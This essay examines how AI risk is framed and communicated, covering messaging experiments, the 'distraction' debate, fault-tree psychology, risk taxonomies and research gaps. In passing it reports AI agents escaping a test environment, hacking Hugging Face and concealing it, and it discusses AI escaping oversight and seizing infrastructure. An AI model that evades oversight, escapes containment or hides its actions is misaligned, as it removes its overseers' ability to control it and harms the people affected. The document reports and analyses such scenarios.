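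Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to interest the public and the media in AI risk. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in the week of its release, though from a very low base. But searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data is a rough guide to what people care about. A statement aimed at experts and officials could also succeed without prompting Google searches.

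The sentence left out how extinction might happen, how likely it is and what anyone should do about it, so people who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside people running companies that were speeding it up. It also left out every other harm. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks the world had to address at the same time. But few people read a press release as closely as the sentence it announces, and some critics took the omission as a claim that those harms didn't matter.

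### The warnings of September 2026

Executives' public warnings in 2026 were less explicit about the outcome than the 2023 sentence, but clearer about what the executives wanted. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither the company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Within a week, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a post about "serious" risks, OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk had recalled his 2014 warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes their statements as calls for a slowdown, which the 2023 sentence did not include.

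ABC's reporter divided the warnings into separate threats and asked outside analysts about them. One was AI that escapes human oversight, seizes vital infrastructure and kills millions of people or everyone. To explain how this could happen, the reporter described recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps getting better at training itself until people can't keep up. The reporter also cited a real case in which about 700 AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and then tried to hide what they had done.

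Analysts who agreed that AI could do substantial harm disagreed sharply about this threat. Peter Slattery, who led work on the MIT risk database, gave it some credence but was very unsure whether the self-improvement loop was feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk got more media hype than its likelihood deserved. This is only one article, but the disagreement makes sense because experts can endorse a general warning together and still differ on how the disaster would happen.

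Other commentators focused on the people issuing the warning rather than the danger. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, argue that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

Many Americans already believed the basic message. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Trippenbach and colleagues, writing a month after the survey, cite other research in which most people consider catastrophe unlikely. Poll answers depend a good deal on the question asked. A person can also agree that extinction is likely and do nothing about it, so experiments that test what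 would make people act are more informative.

### Which messages move people

The experiments below compare individual harms with each other or test one long script. None of them gave one group a single message and another group a list.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. A message scores above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

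Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

This method ranks messages, so one must come last even if all of them would persuade people. Each theme's score also depends on only three sentences. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, in which the speaker had found AI "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Better sentences might also have helped the existential risk theme, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

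A British experiment measured something closer to action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, set out a design in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. Different groups would read about different harms, and researchers would record both what people intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, the trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, the harms scored as follows:

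| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scores exactly 100, so the index is presumably relative, and a score of 14 wouldn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure pools the groups, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

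The jobs theme did best in the American experiment but came well behind the environment in the British one. The American experiment had no environmental theme, so the difference may come from the themes tested as much as from the country. The two experiments had similar results for extinction, and that similarity is harder to attribute to chance or to one researcher's wording.

As further evidence, the forum post notes that about 300 people came to the biggest protest yet held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes far less time than going to a protest.

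Longer formats may suit the extinction message better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. These people chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and the surveys measured beliefs and priorities rather than actions. Still, an evening event about a single frightening thesis evidently can persuade newcomers.

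### The nearest thing to a list

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing a list, in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves to emerging problems and then future catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations.

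Engagious chose this order because it expected listeners to take catastrophic risks more seriously from someone who had already talked about problems they recognized. In July this didn't work well enough. The script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reports a "sizable" persuasive effect, without giving figures, and says many participants were horrified.

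Engagious credits the real incident, and that may be right, but it also changed other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The participants were also different. Nobody heard the catastrophe part alone, so the test can't show whether the list helped.

Participants in a July study supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This complicates the search for the best message, because an advocate who only wants those policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction.

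In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the question was framed. Some of that range may reflect differences in policy rather than framing, since the least popular version was specifically about national-security testing. On a separate question, 84 per cent agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Respondents may have understood loss of control in different ways, as experts do, so their agreement may not reflect a single shared concept. In focus groups for an earlier study that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, some highly engaged AI users talked about "loss of control" in connection with jobs, inequality and the economy.

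### One banner for many complaints

A campaign might need a common theme even if no single harm can persuade everyone to join. A member of Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), observed that complaints about AI remain scattered and local, whereas the climate movement combined scattered concerns into one global demand. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar comparison with "the environment", a label that eventually brought together air quality, biodiversity and energy security.

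"The environment", like "cancer", is a useful label for problems with different causes. The experiments above are not evidence against using a similarly broad label for AI. A campaign under that label could start with concerns about jobs or children and take up catastrophic risk later. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this progression because safety tests and independent audits introduced after a chatbot scandal could also catch worse dangers. They admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

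Not everyone wants a single message. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" has no coherent meaning, and that people who protest against it as a single agent reinforce the companies' hype. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite complaint, that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition.

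A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle part of this. One group would read about extinction, another about jobs, and a third would read a list containing both, in texts of equal length. The researchers would then count petition signatures from each group. The list might get more signatures because it gives each reader something to care about, or fewer because it has no room to make any item vivid.

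### The distraction argument

Critics of the 2023 statement objected instead that it would succeed at the expense of other causes. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected their replies. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted attention on privacy, bias and the environment, because those harms "are actually happening". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, said that focusing on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or don't matter. He added that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the statement regulatory interference and suspected it was an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

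*Big bang, low bar* cites an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The same paper reports a complaint from the global South that the existential framing draws investment into a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries.

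Sætra and Danaher reply that organizations routinely manage risks of very different kinds. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which its carbon-heavy business is no longer viable, and a sensible board wouldn't call either a distraction from the other. They concede that the critics have a case if attention is scarce, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is. Worry isn't obviously scarce, since a person can be very worried about two things, but front-page space and research funding plainly are.

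*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version of the argument, this talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case neither caused the other. In another version, the talk makes technology executives more prominent, and they use their position to argue for self-regulation. The paper accepts that this could distract from present harms, but questions whether the extinction debate is what made the executives prominent.

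### What happened when researchers tested it

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. They ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

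Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

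The existential headlines changed the average ratings by these amounts, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5 scale) | not tested this way | +0.25 (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | not tested this way | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not tested this way | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
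| Impact of immediate harm | not tested this way | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

Because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, they corrected for false positives. Three of the effects in the table remain statistically significant after the correction: the two increases in existential concern on the five-point scale, and the increase in concern about immediate harm in Study 1. The clearest effect on concern about immediate harm is therefore an increase, whereas distraction would have lowered it.

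Study 2's fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3 repeated the measurement with more people and found a small rise. Based on its p-value, the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a slight fall is possible in that sample but one as large as Study 2's is unlikely. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

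In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They also rated the two as about equal in impact if they occurred, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps people gave the top rating to anything very bad. If so, the scale would also miss some changes in how seriously they took present harms.

A factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, separated existential risks from immediate ones, so these participants didn't treat AI risk as one thing. Raising one concern also had little consistent effect on the other.

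Later commentators have mostly accepted the result and debated how widely it applies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it as evidence that worries about AI tend to go together. The piece finds the result more credible because Hoes, who referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, seemed unsympathetic to existential concerns. Hoes made a more cautious claim in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

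### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right to treat the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, and to leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have created a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms.

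Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, far less than years of news coverage, and their ratings didn't require them to choose between concerns the way institutions do. Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for work on AI and raises the share for extinction risk from 20 to 40 per cent. Funding for everything else falls from $8 million to $6 million, even if the trustees care about bias as much as before. But if alarm about extinction persuades the foundation to double its AI budget, funding for everything else rises to $12 million, even with extinction risk taking 40 per cent.

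Similarly, a legislative committee has limited hearing time, and a newspaper has a limited number of reporters. A survey of the public can't show which effect is larger in any of these places, but it could be possible to tell by comparing grant records, committee agendas and news archives from before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. It would still be hard to isolate the statement's effect, because ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier and was changing all three at the same time.

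## Does a chosen frame make researchers and assessors overlook risks?

An assessor who works from a list or a single concept may never think of the dangers it leaves out, whereas a funder who cuts the budget for a risk at least knows that the risk exists. Psychologists have found this effect in experiments, though not in experiments about AI. The evidence on AI research is mostly counts of what people have written, which are harder to interpret than experiments.

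### Why the car won't start

Critch and Russell modelled their decision tree on engineers' fault trees. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete. The same team described the study's design in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

Three groups of college students looked at versions of a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The second group's version left out starting system, ignition and mischief, and the third group's left out battery, fuel and other engine problems. The students were all told in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every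 possibility. Each student then imagined 100 delayed trips and divided them among the branches.

Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 per cent of the failures to "other" and 39 per cent to starting system, ignition and mischief together. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8 per cent to "other", but they assigned only about twice as much as the first group. They had moved roughly 30 of every 100 failures to the causes they could see.

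A second study had the same result, and also found that people shown a pruned tree gave a car a lower overall chance of failing to start. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

These results are a reason not to rely on a catch-all category. Someone who assesses AI risk under the headings "power-seeking" and "other" is much like the students with the pruned tree, and expertise may not help much.

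The right remedy depends on why people underestimate "other." Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They might file them under a branch that is still there (ambiguity), for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Or they might trust that the diagram includes everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed people listing and sorting causes. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it. Clearer definitions would help with ambiguity, but they wouldn't help people think of dangers they had missed.

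### Long lists have the opposite problem

Adding more branches creates an error in the other direction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with what they called support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

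P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, naming the parts usually raises the total:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those asked about "natural causes" said 58 per cent on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages of 22, 18 and 33 per cent add up to 73 per cent.

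Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an assessor gives "misuse" a support of 30 and everything else 70, and so puts misuse at 30 per cent. A longer form then lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud separately, and the assessor thinks of enough examples of each to give it a support of 15. Misuse now has a total support of 45, so its share rises to 45 ÷ (45 + 70), or 39 per cent, although the assessor has learned nothing new.

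Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they split one branch of the car diagram in two, people judged that kind of problem more important. So the full tree isn't a neutral standard for judging the pruned ones. Students may have assigned some of the 39 per cent they gave to starting system, ignition and mischief only because the diagram named them. The experiment shows that estimates depend on the diagram, but we would need repair records to find out which diagram gives the better estimate.

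Neither the fault-tree experiments nor Tversky and Koehler's concerned AI, and the differences could matter. Mechanics can learn from the broken cars they see every day, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so assessors have to rely on news stories, fiction and other people's scenarios. That might make them even more dependent on the list in front of them, or warier of it.

An assessor who replaces a single concept with 24 subdomains will probably report more total risk, and can't easily tell how much of the increase corrects an earlier underestimate. As a precaution, two groups could make separate estimates, one using a short list and the other a long list. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason not to trust either very far.

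### What 74 frameworks mention

By March 2026 the MIT repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues report what share of the documents mention each of their 24 subdomains. These are some of the most common, some of the rarest and a few that matter for the dispute over unifying concepts:

| Subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
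| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% |
| Power centralization | 41% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

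The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. An assessor who uses only one typical framework will therefore have no prompt to consider about two-thirds of the subdomains. Half of the documents don't mention AI pursuing its own goals, the risk that most proposals for a unifying concept start from.

The risks at the bottom of the table may be rare in these documents because they are overlooked, unimportant, or new.

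The topic's newness explains much of the figure for multi-agent risks. These risks arise when AI systems interact, and they include failures between systems with the same goal. Slattery and colleagues cite driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. The models blocked traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, though all of them were trying to clear a path. The first version of the MIT taxonomy, in 2024, had 23 subdomains, none of which covered such risks. By July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* had a companion report on AI agents that included "Multi-Agent Stability" among its main principles.

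The 7 per cent is probably also an undercount. Critch and Russell's taxonomy, one of the 74 documents, uses the stock market crash caused by interacting trading algorithms as an example. But Slattery and colleagues record it as covering only four subdomains, which don't include multi-agent risk. Their coders put each risk in the single most relevant category, and they may have coded this document before the multi-agent category existed.

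Counting documents also doesn't show how thoroughly each one covers a risk. Multi-agent risks appear in 7 per cent of documents but make up 3 per cent of all the risks in the database, because a few documents treat them in detail. Competitive dynamics appear in 21 per cent of documents but make up only 1 per cent of the risks, so many authors mention the race between AI developers but few break it down into separate risks.

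AI welfare is a better candidate for an overlooked risk. The worry is that AI systems might become able to suffer and that people would mistreat them. Only two documents in the sample mention it, but one dates from 2016, so the idea was available to almost everyone else. Many authors may have left it out because they think AI can't suffer, which would be a judgement about importance. Others may never have considered it because they set out to list what AI could do to people. In that case the frame would be responsible, since a list of harms to humans excludes harm to AI by definition. The count doesn't show how many authors fall into each group. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

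The 3 per cent figure also depends on how they chose documents. They looked for broad classifications and generally left out papers on a single category of risk, so a hundred specialist papers on AI welfare would hardly have changed it.

Some of the gaps in coverage are narrowing. According to FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*, 12 per cent of the frameworks in an earlier sample covered competitive dynamics. That sample had 43 documents, so about five covered the subject, compared with 15 or 16 of the 74 in the current sample. Unless MIT recoded the old documents, about a third of the 31 added since must cover it. The number of documents covering AI welfare rose from one to two.

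Governments leave out some of the same things. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again the least covered. Power centralization and environmental harm were also in the bottom five, although around 40 per cent of the frameworks mention each. The repository's researchers suggest that officials write about risks for which legal concepts and technical methods already exist. That would explain why privacy and security were well covered, and it has little to do with whether officials think in terms of one concept or several. The model also tended to overrate coverage when a document used the language of governance, so the high score for "governance failure" may be inflated.

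### Mentions and importance

Neil Thompson, who worked on the MIT repository, said in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that the team wanted to notice when everyone focuses on one risk "while overlooking others of similar importance". However, the repository can show which risks people seldom mention but not which of those are as important as the popular ones, because it doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is.

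For ordinary causes of death, news coverage can be compared with actual death tolls. Slovic and colleagues report a study of two American newspapers over a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Homicide got even more coverage in proportion to its death toll. Readers' estimates of deaths were wrong in similar ways, and their correlation with the deaths reported in the papers was about 0.70. Even here, Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the newspapers had misled their readers, since editors might also print what readers already care about.

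AI researchers have no equivalent of death statistics for future catastrophes. They can say that a risk gets little attention, but to call it neglected they must separately argue that it matters. The newspaper study also gives reason for caution about cause and effect. If people who think in terms of power-seeking write little about unemployment, the concept may have narrowed their view, or they may have chosen it because they were never much worried about unemployment.

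### Taxonomies inherit gaps too

A taxonomy can correct for one author's blind spots when somebody else has already seen the missing risk. Slattery and colleagues started their list of domains from a respected 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and co-authors. After comparing it with other people's lists, they had to add security vulnerabilities, competition between developers, and the whole domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. That domain now appears in 78 per cent of the documents, making it one of the most widely discussed kinds of AI risk.

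Peter Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews may develop "collective blind spots". Compiling a taxonomy from 74 such documents reduces that danger, but the taxonomy still can't include a risk that none of them mentions. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from an existing framework creates a particular "lens".

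One way to avoid this is to start from people's complaints instead of experts' lists. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues collected 5.7 million Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model, given no existing taxonomy, picked out 575,000 about harm from AI, extracted short descriptions of the problems and merged them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions.

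When two of them compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains, it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. It also contained harms that MIT's list lacks. People grieved when a company discontinued or changed an AI companion, gig workers complained about the algorithms that set their pay, and employees struggled with AI tools that their workplaces had adopted too early.

The Reddit taxonomy missed three subdomains, including AI welfare and power centralization. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and they mostly write about their own lives. User frustration was by far the largest category, at 45 per cent of posts. The study's design may also have made AI welfare harder to find, because the coding scheme's options for who suffers a harm covered only people, from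 the post's author to people in general.

Working from the bottom up still involves a frame, because it replaces the concerns of people who write taxonomies with those of people who post on Reddit. This is useful mainly because the two groups overlook different things.

### Two fields that rarely discuss each other

Researchers who study AI risk pay attention to different things depending on their field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers were all those from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they built the safety set by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection.

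Researchers compared the words in the titles and abstracts of AI ethics and safety papers, then sorted the papers by hand into kinds of risk. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors and collusion between AI agents appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Both fields worked on several other problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different reasons. For example, an ethics paper on explaining a model's decision might be about a person who was refused a loan, while a safety paper might be about catching a model that misbehaves.

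Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model read the papers and score how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. By their measure, 95.4 per cent were "disengaged". They counted only 59 papers as "critical bridging", which means addressing the disagreements while working on shared problems. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

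The 95.4 per cent figure may exaggerate the hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they count any paper that scores low. Someone who has found a way to stop a robot from damaging itself while it learns has little reason to discuss facial recognition. The scores are also rough. The researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

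If safety researchers ignore unfair hiring software but ethics researchers study it, the risk isn't being neglected. The greater worry is a problem that each field assumes belongs to the other, or that requires knowledge from both. One possible example is a system whose errors fall mainly on one ethnic group when an attacker tampers with its inputs. About 20 per cent of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and adversarial attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. This may mean that such problems are being overlooked, although the sample is small and one paper can't bridge the fields on every subject.

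### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue more directly that AI safety research overlooks addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to AI. They ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of papers at leading technical conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

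A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and these conferences may be the wrong place to look. Someone who finds that doctors get worse at reading scans after years of AI assistance would probably publish in a medical journal. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the subject has received considerable attention from academics and the media outside technical AI research. Still, ten papers is very few for a worry that ordinary users evidently share. The Reddit taxonomy has a separate subdivision for "AI addiction, dependency and over-reliance".

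Researchers mostly didn't work on deskilling, but it's hard to blame the frame for that. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy already had a category for harms from human-computer interaction, where deskilling would fit, and a third of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention overreliance.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks are overlooked, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. Companies concentrate on risks that the law covers and on problems that would put customers off. Harmful text is easier to identify than a user's gradual loss of skill, which shows up only over many conversations. Researchers need publications and choose problems where progress is likely. Academic work also tends to follow the industry's interests. If these are the real causes, adding another axis to a taxonomy would help little, and funding long-term studies of users would help more.

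### What writing about rogue AI takes for granted

A frame can also hide things within the subject it covers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find undefended assumptions. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 papers. At least two of the three read each paper.

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. Some treat the two as competitors, a tradition that runs from the Turing test to strategy game matches. Others assume that a dangerous AI will be conscious, or will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few discuss who owns the infrastructure that AI needs, how society might respond or what large technology companies stand to gain.

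Bareis and colleagues think these omissions matter because the future the papers describe depends on what they leave out. Suppose an AI system takes over a power grid. An author who thinks of it as a rival mind will be interested in what it wants and how clever it is. But somebody also had to connect it to the grid, and a company or a regulator had to allow that. People can influence those decisions now, whatever the system turns out to want.

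Of these studies, this review comes closest to showing how a unifying concept might narrow people's view, but its sample limits what one can conclude. The search terms included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", and the reviewers kept only papers that focused mainly on existential risk, so they were unlikely to find many studies of corporate power. They also left out blogs, books and preprints, which they say dominate the debate. Critch's story about competing companies and Christiano's about bad measurements both appeared in that informal literature, and both are about institutions as much as machines. Power-seeking, as Carlsmith presents it, also doesn't depend on an AI that fears death. The review fairly criticizes many published papers, but some of the faults it finds may come from those papers rather than from the concept.

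### How to tell whether the frame is responsible

An experiment modelled on the car study could test the effect directly. Researchers would give several hundred risk assessors the same description of a planned AI system and the same amount of time to list its risks. One randomly chosen group would work from a single concept, such as loss of control, plus an "other" box. Another would work from a multi-axis taxonomy, and a third would start with a blank page. Judges who didn't know which group had produced each list would compare it with a master list that a separate panel had drawn up beforehand.

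The test needs a group that starts with a blank page, to show whether having a frame helps at all. The LessWrong writer whose small grid turned up two missing threats might have thought of them anyway after another hour with the original list. A single concept could also lead people to miss more risks than a taxonomy does and still be better than no frame. The judges would need to count implausible entries too, since people given a form with 24 headings may be tempted to write something under each.

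Russo and Kolzow's approach would help explain any difference. Assessors who can name a missing risk when asked, but have filed it under the wrong heading, need better definitions, while those who can't name it need a prompt or a colleague from another field.

Evidence from real research would be harder to interpret. MIT added a multi-agent category to its list, so a partial test could check whether researchers who use the list took up the subject sooner than similar researchers who don't. Interest in AI agents was growing quickly at the same time, so both groups would need to have been equally exposed to that trend. It would also help to follow researchers who change frames and see whether their topics began to change before or after the switch.

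If assessors in all three groups of the experiment miss the same risks, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their training or the news they read, and changing the form would be a waste of effort. If they readily list deskilling but never work on it, a foundation that wants the research done would have to pay for it.

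## Which approach leads to better priorities?

A foundation that funds work on AI risk could rank the risks and start with the highest. That works well if reducing one risk leaves the others unchanged or reduces them too. But some measures lower one risk and raise another. A foundation that counts only the first risk will overlook the increase in the second, and it may fund a measure that does more harm than good. The choice between one concept and several categories therefore affects priorities most when measures conflict in this way.

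### Tighter control or wider distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses these conflicts in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026. He imagines that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks what might have caused it. His answers fall into five families, which can overlap:

- catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons
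- misalignment and loss of control
- concentration of power, in which a few people come to control a democratic country through extreme wealth or an authoritarian takeover
- a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the result

Like Ngo, Barak sees a tension between the fear that AI will spread too widely and the fear that a few people will control it. Tighter control might mean limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies, keeping research secret and restricting open models. Wider distribution might mean broad access to AI and more openness about how governments and AI companies use it internally. He thinks neither extreme would end well and wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks.

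The right balance can differ even between two kinds of misuse. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so he would put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. For example, a hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install patches and watch its network around the clock. He is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

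Not everyone shares Barak's optimism about cybersecurity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. Forecasters who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits are slow to change. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so he and these forecasters could both be right about different periods.

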